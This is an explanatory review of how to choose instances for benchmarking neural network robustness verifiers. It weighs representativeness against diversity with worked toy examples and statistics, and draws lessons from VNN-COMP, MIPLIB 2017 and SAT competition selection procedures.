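# Choosing instances for a fair benchmark of neural network robustness verifiers: representativeness and diversity

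## Local robustness, verifiers and verification instances

A neural network can classify a photograph correctly but misclassify a copy with changes too small for a person to notice, called an adversarial example. A robustness verifier is a program that tries either to prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input or to find one. Testing inputs one at a time cannot provide that proof, because even a short distance contains far more inputs than anyone could try, so a verifier has to analyze them all together. Research groups compare verifiers on a shared set of test problems, and the results depend heavily on which problems are included.

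In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) calls robustness the most-studied correctness property of neural networks. It gets this attention partly because it is easy to state. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove an image classifier correct the way one can prove a factorial routine correct. But it makes sense to require of almost any classifier that small changes to the input don't change the answer. Verifiers can also handle other properties, for instance that a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

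### The property and the instance

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and computes a score f_k(x) for each class k. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Let x0 be an input whose correct class is y. The margin at any input x is the lead of class y over its closest rival:

μ(x) = the minimum, over all classes k other than y, of f_y(x) − f_k(x)

The margin is positive exactly when the network answers y. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to each input value, so the allowed inputs form a box around x0:

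B_ε(x0) = all x with |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε for every position i

For an image, ε = 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two steps in either direction on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The network is locally robust at x0 if the minimum of μ(x) over B_ε(x0) is greater than zero. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, and other papers differ from it only in notation or small details. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) calls the task of deciding whether this property holds local robustness verification. The property is local because it concerns the neighbourhood of one input, so a network may be robust at one photograph but not at another.

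A verification problem, or instance, consists of a network, an input and a radius. Competitions add a time limit. A single network with 10,000 test images and a few radii yields tens of thousands of instances, so benchmark designers have to choose a subset.

A toy network small enough to work out by hand will serve for the rest of this section. It has one input number x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is off (output zero) for negative z and passes positive z through unchanged. The margin is

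μ(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

and the input to check is x0 = 0. At most one of the two neurons is on at any x, so the margin is just 1 − |x|. Its minimum over the interval from −ε to ε is 1 − ε, and the network is locally robust at 0 for every ε below 1.

### Sat, unsat, timeout and error

In the standard file format, a specification describes a counterexample, which is an input in B_ε(x0) with μ(x) ≤ 0. The answer sat (satisfiable) therefore means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, while unsat (unsatisfiable) means that none exists and the network is locally robust.

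Anyone can check a sat answer, up to rounding error, by running the network once on the counterexample, but an unsat answer has no such quick check. A run can also leave the property undecided if it times out, ends with an error such as a crash, or returns "unknown", which means the verifier stopped without a conclusion.

Given enough time, a complete verifier decides every instance correctly, while an incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs. Verification is NP-complete even for common robustness properties (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*), so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves instances undecided and reports them as timeouts.

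### How a modern verifier works

Verifiers try fast methods before slow ones. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) shows how much time this can save, using two incomplete methods on a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The slower method alone took 156 minutes and proved robustness for 22% of the inputs. When the faster method went first and the slower one ran only on the inputs left unproven, the run took 72 minutes and proved 36%. The slower method should in principle have matched that figure alone, but it failed to converge on some inputs. At most 48% of the inputs could have been robust, so up to 12% may have been robust but unproven.

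**Search.** A typical verifier first looks for a counterexample, often with projected gradient descent. It picks a starting point in the box, computes the direction in which the margin falls fastest, takes a step that way, moves the point back into the box if it has left, and repeats. On the toy network with ε = 1.2, a search that starts at x = 0.3 moves right until it reaches the edge at 1.2. The margin there is −0.2, so the point is a counterexample and the verifier answers sat. A search that starts at exactly x = 0 could get stuck because the margin peaks there, so the starting point should be random. With ε = 0.8, the search from x = 0.3 ends at the edge with a margin of 0.2. It finds no counterexample, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

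**Bounds.** The verifier next computes a lower bound on the margin over the entire box. If the bound is positive, the instance is unsat. If it is zero or negative, either the network is not robust or the bound is too loose, and the verifier cannot determine which.

The simplest bounds are intervals. For each neuron, the program computes the lowest and highest value it could take, given the ranges of the neurons before it. On the toy network, both neurons receive a value between −ε and ε, so both output a value between 0 and ε, and the margin is at least 1 − 2ε. The true minimum is 1 − ε. The interval bound is lower because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and allows both to output ε at once, which cannot happen for any single x. Interval bounds therefore prove the toy network robust only for ε below 0.5.

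Verification is difficult because some neurons can be either on or off, depending on which allowed input arrives. If l and u are the lowest and highest values a neuron can receive, the neuron is unstable when l < 0 < u. When l is at least 0, the neuron passes its value through, and when u is at most 0, it outputs zero, so the verifier can treat it exactly in both cases.

The best tools of 2026 use linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals. CROWN, which *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on, encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line is αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1 that the program can tune. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the area between these lines and the true function the relaxation error.

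The toy network is a little too easy for linear bounds. Its two upper lines are (x + ε)/2 and (−x + ε)/2, so x cancels in their sum and the bound on the margin is exactly 1 − ε. Linear bounds alone therefore prove robustness over the whole robust range. Terms rarely cancel this neatly in larger networks. For example, subtracting a ReLU from an identical copy of itself gives zero everywhere, but for inputs between −1 and 1 the best lower bound that the two lines allow is −1/2. From here on, the toy verifier uses only intervals, so that its bounds fall short as linear bounds do on real networks.

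**Branch and bound.** When search and bounds both fail, a complete verifier splits the problem. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the usual loop:

1. Take a problem from the queue (at first, the original one) and compute a lower bound on its margin.
2. If the bound is positive, this problem is finished.
3. If it is not, pick an unstable neuron and put two new problems in the queue: one in which the neuron's input is at least zero, and one in which it is negative.
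4. Repeat. If the queue empties, every case has a proof and the answer is unsat.

In each of the two new problems, the chosen neuron is linear, so its relaxation error vanishes. For the toy network with ε = 0.8, the interval bound is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the verifier splits on the sign of x. If x lies between 0 and 0.8, the first neuron outputs at most 0.8 and the second is off, which gives a bound of 0.2. By symmetry, the bound for negative x is also 0.2. Both bounds are positive, so the answer is unsat after three bound computations. The same split works for every ε from 0.5 up to 1, because each half has the bound 1 − ε.

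Splitting every unstable neuron leaves nothing to approximate, which makes the method complete. It also makes the method slow, because n unstable neurons have up to 2^n combinations of on and off, or about 10^30 for a hundred neurons. The aim is to finish long before exploring them all. Ren and colleagues recorded the trees of subproblems that α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, produced for five image classifiers, and report tree sizes from 163 for one MNIST network to 2,535 for another. The order of splitting also matters. In a toy example in *Learning to Split* (2025), splitting one neuron first immediately closes half of the tree, while splitting the other first closes nothing.

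In the toy network, splitting on the sign of x also shortens the input interval, which any bounding method can exploit. In a larger network, a split may impose a condition such as x − y ≥ 0, which plain bound propagation cannot use. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN method includes every split in the linear bounds through an extra tunable parameter, β. With this method, branch and bound ran up to a thousand times faster than versions that call a linear-programming solver for each subproblem. β-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

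### Hard instances lie in the middle

The toy network has three ranges of ε, and a different step settles each:

| ε | True minimum margin | Interval bound | Answer | What settles it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.5 (e.g. 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.4 | unsat | interval bounds |
| from 0.5 to just under 1 (e.g. 0.8) | 0.2 | −0.6 | unsat | splitting at zero |
| 1 and above (e.g. 1.2) | −0.2 | −1.4 | sat | search |

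Robustness is usually easy to prove at small radii and easy to refute with a counterexample at large ones, so the hard instances are in between. On a real network, these instances may need thousands of splits, whereas the toy example needs one. The radius at which they begin depends on the verifier, since tighter bounds increase it.

Bosman and colleagues encountered this middle range with three small MNIST networks and ten images. They tried radii between 0.001 and 0.4, then searched in steps of 0.002 for the point where the answer changes from unsat to sat, with a limit of one hour per instance. Of 798 instances, 285 were unsat, 36 were sat, 3 ended in errors, and 474 timed out, with timeouts especially common near that point. The share of timeouts is inflated because they deliberately sampled that region densely and used a general-purpose optimisation solver, SYMPHONY, which does not search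 for counterexamples first. Most of the instances they expected to be sat also timed out, so large radii, though easy for a verifier that starts with such a search, are not necessarily easy for other verifiers.

VNN-COMP offers a cleaner look at what each step contributes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an entry named SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that searches, computes linear bounds and then stops. It never splits. The table sets it beside α,β-CROWN on four families, a family being a set of related instances that someone proposed together. (The competition's own word for a family is "benchmark", which here means the whole set of instances.)

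| Family | Instances | Counterexamples: SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| malbeware (malware classification) | 150 | 29 / 29 | 120 / 121 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 1,080 | 662 / 662 | 161 / 418 |
| linearizenn (controller approximation) | 60 | 1 / 1 | 14 / 59 |
| Challenging Certified Training (image classification) | 60 | 11 / 11 | 0 / 27 |

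The two programs find equally many counterexamples in every row and differ only in the number of proofs. Splitting does not explain all of this difference, because α,β-CROWN also has other techniques and ran on a graphics processor, while SuperSimple did not. Still, the pattern fits the view of Troxell and colleagues that robust but difficult instances are the informative ones. There are exceptions, such as soundnessbench, a family built to test whether verifiers give wrong answers, on which SuperSimple found no counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 45.

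### Why the choice of instances matters

Competitions and papers rank verifiers largely by how many instances they solve within the time limit, so the choice of instances can change the result. Suppose verifier A searches and computes interval bounds, and verifier B does the same but can also split. On 100 copies of the toy problem with radii below 0.5 or above 1, both verifiers solve all 100. If the radii are instead between 0.5 and 1, B solves all 100 and A solves none.

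The same thing happens with real tools. On linearizenn, nine entries solved all 60 instances, including the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. On Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 and NeuralSAT solved 20. The order can also reverse. SuperSimple beat NNV, a long-established tool from Vanderbilt University, by 149 to 136 on malbeware but lost to it by 15 to 60 on linearizenn. König and colleagues found no single best verifier across the networks, data sets and radii they tested, so a benchmark's mix of instances can decide which verifier comes first.

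## Representativeness and diversity: definitions and why they conflict

If the mix of instances can determine which verifier ranks first, designers need a standard for choosing it. König and colleagues say a benchmark should be both representative and diverse. They define representativeness as how well the benchmark's difficulty matches that of real-world instances from the same problem class, and diversity as coverage of a wide range of difficulties. These goals conflict when real instances are mostly easy, because a set that matches them will contain few hard ones.

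The definitions come from research on optimisation, where programs search for the best solution to a problem, such as the shortest round trip through a list of cities. König and colleagues credit them to a 2004 textbook by Holger Hoos (also a co-author of König's) and Thomas Stützle, and to *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a survey of good practice.

### Four properties of a good problem set

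The survey lists four desirable properties. The right-hand column of this table translates them to robustness verification.

| Property | In optimisation | In robustness verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diverse | Problems range from easy to difficult and differ in their characteristics | Instances range from easy to hard and come from networks of different sizes and types |
| Representative | Problems include the difficulties typical of real-world instances | Networks, inputs and radii resemble those that users need to check |
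| Scalable and tunable | Designers can set characteristics such as the number of variables | Designers can change the radius or the size of the network |
| Known solutions | Designers publish the best possible solution, or the best so far | Designers know the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, without relying on a verifier |

It is easy to check whether a set is tunable and has known solutions. The toy network from the previous section has both properties because anyone can pick a radius and work out the answer by hand. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues point out that diversity and representativeness are harder to assess.

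Vermetten, Dinu and Gallagher (2025), in *A Standardized Benchmark Set of Clustering Problem Instances for Comparing Black-Box Optimizers*, addressed all four properties for a new set of 40 problems, each of which asks for the best way to group data points into clusters. They argued that the set is representative because relabelling the clusters changes nothing, and this kind of symmetry occurs in many real problems but in few existing benchmarks. They tested diversity by running 128 versions of one algorithm 25 times on each problem, or 128,000 runs in total, and found that the number of variables had the largest effect on the gap between the best and worst versions' final results.

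They also separated diversity of performance (some problems are easy, others hard) from diversity of characteristics (problems are hard for different reasons). A benchmark needs both kinds because, as Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues note, a problem that one algorithm can't solve may be easy for another. The large-radius instances in the previous section are an example. A set that varies widely in hardness for one verifier might therefore vary little for another, and including varied networks and properties makes this less likely.

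### What "representative" means

Authors use "representative" in at least three ways. In *Robust Benchmark Set Selection for Boolean Constraint Solvers*, Hoos, Kaufmann and colleagues call a set representative if it draws on a variety of problem classes, which is close to what other authors call diverse. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues ask that the set include the difficulties typical of real instances, and Vermetten and colleagues use a similar test. König and colleagues refer to how well the set's difficulties match those of real instances, which suggests that the proportions should be right too.

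Only the requirement about proportions conflicts with diversity. If a set only has to include the typical difficulties, a designer can add as many hard instances as they like without making it less representative. But then the share of instances a verifier solves on the benchmark doesn't predict the share it would solve in use. The rest of this section therefore uses "representativeness" to mean matching proportions.

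This standard is demanding. König and colleagues took their networks from the verification literature and assumed that these resemble the networks on which researchers generally evaluate verifiers. This assumption is reasonable, but it concerns what researchers test, while the definition König and colleagues give refers to real-world instances.

### The case for representativeness

Someone with a thousand instances to check wants to know how many of them a verifier will solve. The designer can estimate this directly from a random sample of such instances, without a theory of what makes an instance hard. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues point out that benchmark studies usually end with a claim about how well an algorithm performs, and that a more representative set makes this claim stronger.

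The survey also discusses the "no free lunch" theorems of Wolpert and Macready (1997), according to which, roughly, no optimisation algorithm beats another on average over all possible problems. Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice, since real problems are far from arbitrary. Regardless of that dispute, the survey advises authors to tie each claim about an algorithm to the class of problems they tested and to flag any extrapolation beyond it. For example, a report that a verifier solves 94% of instances means little unless the reader knows which instances were used.

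A benchmark can become less representative over time. If its instances are public and never change, developers can tune their programs to them until good scores no longer indicate good performance on real problems. The survey therefore recommends updating problem sets continually.

### The case for diversity

A set can match real use and still be poor at separating the programs under comparison, because most of its instances may be too easy or too hard. Hoos, Kaufmann and colleagues found this imbalance in competitions for answer set programming, a form of logic programming, although the competition instances did not necessarily resemble real applications. In three successive competitions, only about 10% of the instances were informative for clasp, a leading solver. It either solved the others within 9 seconds or failed to solve them within the 900-second time limit. The informative 10% has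 little influence on a total over all instances, so a real improvement in a solver can be hard to see.

Totals can also mislead developers who tune their programs. *Local Search Algorithms for SAT* (Hoos and Stützle, 2000) gives an example with randomised solvers for SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. These solvers restart from a random point after a set number of steps. Suppose restarting gives no advantage on any individual instance, which Hoos and Stützle found to be approximately true of relatively hard instances. If a developer pools the running times from many instances, one number of steps will still appear to be best. That setting lets the solver complete more instances in a given time, but only because it spends less time on the hard ones. Hoos and Stützle consider this bias towards easy problems undesirable in all but very special applications.

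That setting might satisfy someone who only wants as many instances solved as possible, but not a developer who wants a better algorithm, because the solver is no faster on any instance. Breaking down the results by hardness would show the developer what had happened, but this requires enough instances at each level.

### Two different quantities

The conflict is easier to see in symbols. Let the target population be all the instances that some group of users will need to check. Divide it into groups by hardness, and write W_h for the share of the population in group h. Let p_h(V) be the fraction of group h that verifier V solves within the time limit. The solve rate over the whole population is then

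S(V) = Σ_h W_h · p_h(V)

A representative benchmark estimates S(V). If designers draw n instances at random from the population, the fraction that V solves is an unbiased estimate of S(V). Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(S(1 − S)/n).

A diverse benchmark estimates the individual rates p_h(V). Designers draw n_h instances from each group, and the standard error for group h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h). If they take equally many from each of H groups and report the overall fraction solved, they are estimating

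E(V) = (1/H) · Σ_h p_h(V)

This is the solve rate on an imaginary population in which all groups are the same size. Drawing more instances doesn't bring E(V) closer to S(V), because they are different quantities.

### An invented example

In this invented example, verifier A is reliable on easy instances but useless on hard ones, while verifier B occasionally fails on easy instances but does much better on the hard ones.

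| | Share of population | A solves | B solves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Medium | 8% | 50% | 75% |
| Hard | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| **Whole population, S(V)** | | **94%** | **92.5%** |
| **Equal groups, E(V)** | | **50%** | **73%** |

A does better on the population and B does better with equal groups, and both results are correct. Out of 1,000 real instances, A leaves 60 unsolved (40 medium and 20 hard) and B leaves 75 (45 easy, 20 medium and 10 hard). B rarely fails on an easy instance, but there are so many easy instances that its 45 failures on them outnumber the 30 additional medium and hard instances it solves.

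To rule out this kind of reversal, Hoos and colleagues propose the condition that an algorithm that beats a baseline on the selected set should also beat it on the larger set the instances came from. They do not require the converse, since one kind of instance may dominate the larger set. With equal groups, the example violates their condition, because B beats A on the selected set but loses to A on the larger set.

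A random sample can also contain too few hard instances. A sample of 100 contains two on average, but it has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of containing none and a 40% chance of containing at most one. Such a benchmark could easily fail to show that B solves half of the hard instances and A solves none.

It is also unreliable for ranking the two verifiers. If A's success on a medium instance is independent of B's, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3 points, twice A's true lead of 1.5 points. B then scores higher than A in roughly one sample in four. Raising A's lead to twice its standard error would take about 1,700 random instances.

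With 33 instances from each group, B's expected lead is 23 points and the standard error of the difference is about 5, so B almost always wins. This result is strong evidence about E(V), but it favours the wrong verifier for anyone whose instances resemble the population. A reader could mistake it for better evidence about which verifier to use.

The result also depends on how the designers define "hard". If they had defined it as "A times out", A's score of zero on the hard group would follow from the definition. Hoos and Stützle wanted to keep their choice of algorithms from biasing their benchmark set, and the same concern applies here. Designers who use running times to form the groups should not take those times only from one of the verifiers they are comparing.

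### Weighting the groups back

A designer who has drawn equal groups can still estimate the population figure by giving each group its true share. If p̂_h is the fraction of the sampled instances in group h that a verifier solves, the estimate and its variance are

Ŝ = Σ_h W_h · p̂_h

Var(Ŝ) = Σ_h W_h² · p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

For A, the expected value is 0.9 × 100% + 0.08 × 50% + 0.02 × 0% = 94%, and for B it is 92.5%, so weighting restores the population result. It comes at a price in precision. For B with 33 instances per group, the variance is

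- easy: 0.9² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 33 = 0.001166
- medium: 0.08² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 33 = 0.000036
- hard: 0.02² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 33 = 0.000003

The total is 0.001205, so the standard error is 3.5 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random sample of 100. Nearly all of the variance comes from the easy group, where 33 instances now represent 90% of the population. But the standard error of B's solve rate on hard instances falls to 9 points, from about 35 in a typical random sample, which contains only two hard instances.

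The effect of equal groups on precision depends on the verifier. A solves every easy instance, so the easy group adds nothing to its variance, and its standard error falls from 2.4 points to 0.7. A designer can also use unequal groups. With 70 easy, 15 medium and 15 hard instances, B's weighted score has a standard error of 2.5 points, slightly better than with the random sample, and its rate on hard instances has a standard error of 13 points. In this example, including a moderate excess of medium and hard instances loses almost no precision in the weighted score.

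Representativeness and diversity therefore compete less for space in the benchmark than one might expect. The main difficulty is weighting the groups, which works only if the instances in each group are a random sample from that part of the population and the designers know the shares W_h. Each group also needs at least one instance, because otherwise there is no estimate p̂_h to weight.

Errors in the shares can change the winner. Suppose there are still four medium instances for every hard one, but the designers are unsure how many instances are easy. A is ahead as long as medium and hard instances together make up less than one seventh of the population, or about 14%. They make up 10% in the example, but if the true figure were 15%, B would win by 91.25% to 91%. To find the mistake, the designers would need better information about what users verify, because sampling more instances within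 each group would not reveal it.

### The right mix depends on the question

For someone choosing a single verifier for a known stream of instances, the population weights are right, and A is the better choice. If they can run both verifiers, the group rates are also useful. Out of 1,000 instances, the two together would solve all 900 easy ones, 60 to 80 medium ones and 10 hard ones, for a total of 970 to 990. From the overall scores of 940 and 925 alone, one could conclude only that the total is between 940 and 1,000.

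A developer trying to improve A would learn most from the medium and hard groups, since A has nothing left to gain on easy instances. *ASlib* (2015) observes that competitions also tend to emphasise instances that are hard for current solvers, to encourage new research. It presents a library for testing programs that choose a suitable solver for each instance, and notes that people who build such programs need the wide range of easy and hard instances that occurs in practice.

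No single mix suits all of these people if the benchmark reports only the total number of instances solved. Designers can serve more of them by publishing each verifier's solve rate for each hardness group, along with their best estimate of the group's share in real use. A reader with different instances can then substitute their own shares and see whether A or B ranks first.

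## How optimisation and SAT benchmarks select their instances

Publishing solve rates for each hardness group helps only if the groups contain suitable instances, so a designer needs a procedure for collecting, measuring and selecting candidates. Researchers in optimisation and SAT solving have worked on such procedures since the early 1990s. Most start from a large pool of submitted instances, discard those that can't help compare solvers, and limit how much any one kind or source can contribute.

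### Three ways to judge a set

According to Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues, a designer can assess how varied a set of instances is from the instances' characteristics (feature space), from how algorithms perform on them (performance space), or from both together (instance space analysis).

A feature is a measurable characteristic of an instance, such as its number of variables. If a designer measures ten features, each instance becomes a point in a ten-dimensional space, and similar instances lie close together. Clustering the points shows which kinds of instance are plentiful and which are missing. This method doesn't use running times, so it doesn't directly favour any algorithm. But the features may miss whatever makes an instance hard. The toy network from the first section has two neurons, and both are unstable at every radius. If the features are the number of neurons and the number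 of unstable neurons, the instances with ε = 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2 look identical, although a different step settles each.

A designer working in performance space runs several algorithms on every instance and looks for instances on which their results differ. If the score is the number of instances solved, an instance that all or none of the algorithms solve has no effect on the ranking. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues suggest borrowing two measures from research on portfolios, which are sets of algorithms run together. An algorithm's marginal contribution is the number of instances that the portfolio would no longer solve without it. Its Shapley value is the average number of solved instances it adds, over all orders in which the algorithms could join the portfolio.

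Suppose verifiers A and B solve the same eight of ten instances, while C solves one of those eight and the remaining two. A and B each have a marginal contribution of zero, because the other solves the same instances, and C has a marginal contribution of two. The Shapley value splits each instance equally among the verifiers that solve it, which gives A and B 3.83 each and C 2.33. The plain totals of 8, 8 and 3 don't show that only C solves the last two instances.

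If the designer had not tested C, those two instances would have looked unsolvable, and a designer who keeps only informative instances might have discarded them. Doerr, Ye and colleagues (2019) gave a similar warning in *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler*. They ran 12 algorithms on 23 candidate problems and judged some of the problems obsolete because these did little to separate the algorithms, but they cautioned that the same problems might be useful for testing other algorithms. They assume that no fixed, "ultimate" set of problems can exist.

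Smith-Miles and colleagues introduced instance space analysis, which combines instance features with algorithm performance. The designer computes features for every instance, runs the algorithms, and uses the features that correlate with hardness to plot the instances on a map. The designer then marks each algorithm's footprint, the region where it does well. If two verifiers differ only in that one can split, the footprint of the one that can't should lie roughly inside the other's. The map also shows gaps where the benchmark has no instances, though a gap may be a region where no real instance would fall. The method depends on good features and a good choice of algorithms.

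These methods describe only the instances a designer already has. A set can be spread evenly over feature space and separate the algorithms well without resembling any problem users need to solve.

### MIPLIB 2017: selection as an optimisation problem

MIPLIB is a standard library for mixed integer programming (MIP), which is minimising a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Gleixner, Hendel and Gamrath (2021) explain in *MIPLIB 2017* how they and a committee of researchers, including developers of nine solvers, compiled the library's sixth version. Its collection of 1,065 instances covers as many kinds of problem as possible and includes some instances that nobody has solved. A subset of 240, called the benchmark, is for comparing solvers.

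The pool held 5,721 instances, of which 3,670 were new and the rest came from an earlier call for submissions. It was very uneven, and the largest group was 360 versions of a single production-planning problem. Gleixner and colleagues therefore decided that the mix of submissions should not determine the mix in the library. This makes sense, because how often a problem appears in such a pool depends on how many versions its owner chose to submit.

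One source, the free online service NEOS, came closer to a record of actual use. It solved more than a million MIP instances for its users between 2014 and 2016. To draw a sample, the contributors took 14,571 instances that had needed more than five minutes, dropped those of extreme size and suspected duplicates, and sorted the remaining 6,531 into at most 64 clusters. They took every instance from clusters of one or two, about half from clusters of three to ten, and about a tenth from larger ones, which gave 710 instances. The sample that reached the committee therefore contained no easy instances. Within the 6,531, though, an analyst could correct for the uneven sampling by weighting the instances, since each one from a large cluster represents about ten.

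Gleixner and colleagues next computed 105 features in 11 groups, such as size, types of variable and types of constraint. They first applied simple reductions that all solvers perform anyway, because a raw file can give a false impression of the problem. The reductions removed 15% of the variables on average and showed that 55 instances were either trivial or not true MIP problems. They also ran eight solvers on every instance with a limit of four hours, which took almost 40 years of processor time. All eight solved 1,155 of the instances, and 1,969 remained unsolved.

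An instance qualified for the benchmark only if at least one solver finished it within four hours and the median running time was above ten seconds. Of the 5,666 non-trivial instances, 1,958 were too hard by this rule and 741 were too easy. The committee excluded unsolved instances because four in the 2003 version were still unsolved 15 years later. Other rules excluded instances with extreme numbers or inconsistent results across solvers. In total, 3,407 instances failed at least one rule but could still enter the collection.

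The selection itself was a series of optimisation problems, which the team solved with a MIP solver:

1. From each group of more than five related instances, keep five or ten, chosen so that the two most similar ones are as far apart in feature space as possible. This left 2,182 instances.
2. Cluster these instances 11 times, once for each group of features. A single clustering on all 105 features would be unreliable, because distances in so many dimensions become nearly equal and unimportant features can drown out a crucial one.
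3. For the collection, choose as many instances as possible while keeping all 11 clusterings balanced, with extra weight for instances that qualify for the benchmark.
4. For the benchmark, choose from the 499 qualifying instances in the collection. Keep the balance across the 11 feature clusterings and 24 more based on running times, three for each solver, so that the choice doesn't favour a solver by accident.

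"Balanced" has an exact meaning here. Let n_c be the number of instances chosen from cluster c, and let v_c measure how much the instances in that cluster differ from each other (for the running-time clusterings, v_c is just the cluster's size). The selection must satisfy

(1 − t) · v_c · r ≤ n_c ≤ (1 + t) · v_c · r

where r is a rate common to all clusters of one clustering, and t is a tolerance. Unusually small clusters are exempt from the lower limit and unusually large ones from the upper limit. The team set t to 0.5, so one cluster can supply up to three times as many instances as another with the same v_c. The tolerance strongly affects the result. No selection satisfied the constraints at 0.1, while 0.3 gave a collection of 740 instances and 0.9 gave 1,140.

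The selection rules also allowed at most five instances from each group of related ones in the collection, and at most two in the benchmark. Problems with only yes-or-no variables could make up at most 20% of either set, because they come more often from academic puzzles than from industry.

The benchmark also deliberately favours hard instances. Its objective gives each instance a weight of 1 + √T/20, where T is the fastest solver's time in seconds. An instance that takes one second has a weight of 1.05, and one that takes the full four hours has a weight of 7. On 48% of the instances in the resulting set, at least five of the eight solvers failed.

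Gleixner and colleagues compared running times on the 240 chosen instances with those on all 499 candidates. The benchmark was significantly harder for four solvers, and they found no significant difference for the other four. They conclude that the selection achieved hardness and representativeness equally well. This is generous, because the easiest and hardest instances had already been removed from the 499 candidates, so similar running times do not show that the benchmark represents real use. They do warn readers elsewhere not to use average performance on the benchmark to choose a solver for a particular application.

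The features identified related instances better than the team expected. Two instances from the same group of related problems were close neighbours in feature space 73% of the time, against 0.7% for a random pair. This test is partly circular because some of the groups came from clustering the features, but excluding those groups raised the figure to about 81%.

The 240 instances are not a random sample of any hardness group, so users cannot weight their results back to the pool in the way the previous section described. Gleixner and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose many settings by hand, including the features, the number of clusters and the meaning of "easy", and that these choices had a large effect on the outcome.

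### SAT: hardness classes, random draws and limits on sources

SAT competitions sort instances by running time. Hoos and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2012 SAT Challenge ran five of the best earlier solvers on every available instance. The competition's time limit was 900 seconds.

| Class | Result for the five solvers | Target share of the set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | All finish within 90 seconds | 0% |
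| Medium | All finish within 900 seconds, but not all within 90 | 50% |
| Hard | At least one finishes within 2,700 seconds, but not all within 900 | 50% |
| Too hard | None finishes within 2,700 seconds | 0% |

No single source could supply more than 10% of the set. Medium instances help to rank the weaker solvers, while hard ones separate the best and leave room for progress. These difficulty classes depend on which solvers the organisers run, and they go out of date. The organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition classified industrial instances using two winners from 2007 and the widely used solver MiniSat, and acknowledged that the labels were relative to the best solvers of 2007.

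Hoos and colleagues wanted a method without sharp class boundaries. Their algorithm takes a pool of instances, their features, the running times of a few good solvers, and a target distribution of hardness, such as a bell curve. It works as follows:

1. Remove instances that no solver finishes within the time limit, and those that all solvers finish within a small part of it (10% in their tests).
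2. Cluster the remaining instances by their features.
3. Draw a hardness value at random from the target distribution and find the instance closest to it.
4. Add that instance to the benchmark unless its cluster already has more than its allowed share, and repeat until the benchmark is full.

Hardness here can be the average running time over the solvers. If half of the solvers finish an instance at once and half time out, its average is about half the time limit, and sampling from a bell curve centred there will often select it. Such an instance separates the solvers very well, although it isn't moderately hard for any of them.

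To test the algorithm, they tuned the solver clasp automatically, once on the full pool and once on the selected instances, and compared the two tuned versions on the full pool. The table shows average running times in seconds when the target was a bell curve, with each timeout counted as ten times the time limit.

| Pool | Instances in pool | Selected | Untuned | Tuned on full pool | Tuned on selection |
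| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT, applications | 649 | 200 | 4,629 | 4,162 | 3,997 |
| SAT, crafted puzzles | 850 | 200 | 5,226 | 5,120 | 5,056 |
| Answer set programming | 2,589 | 300 | 2,496 | 1,239 | 1,072 |

Tuning on the smaller set worked better in all three cases, although the gain was only 1% for the crafted puzzles and 4% for the applications. The selected sets also took much less processor time to run. On the answer set problems, one run of untuned clasp took 25 hours instead of 215. The evidence is limited because clasp was the only solver tuned and was also one of the solvers used to define hardness. The results also depended on the shape of the target distribution. With a log-normal target, which has a long tail of hard instances, clasp tuned on the selected application instances was slower on the full pool than untuned clasp.

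The algorithm stops a cluster from supplying too many instances, but a cluster can still supply too few, as when one cluster of 141 answer set problems contributed a single instance. On instances that the algorithm had discarded as too easy, or whose features took too long to compute, the solver version tuned on the selection ranged from 300 times faster to ten times slower than the version tuned on the full pool. Hoos and colleagues therefore advise against discarding too many easy instances.

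In the current competition, entrants supply many of the instances. According to the SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* page, each team in the main track must submit 20 new ones. At least ten must take MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. This rule brings in new problems every year, but it also gives teams a reason to send ones that suit their solver. The organisers use at most 20 instances per participant, which is 5% of the 400 in the 2025 main track. A month before submissions were due, SAT Competition (2026) also published the script that compiles its benchmark, so the organisers couldn't easily adapt the method to the entries.

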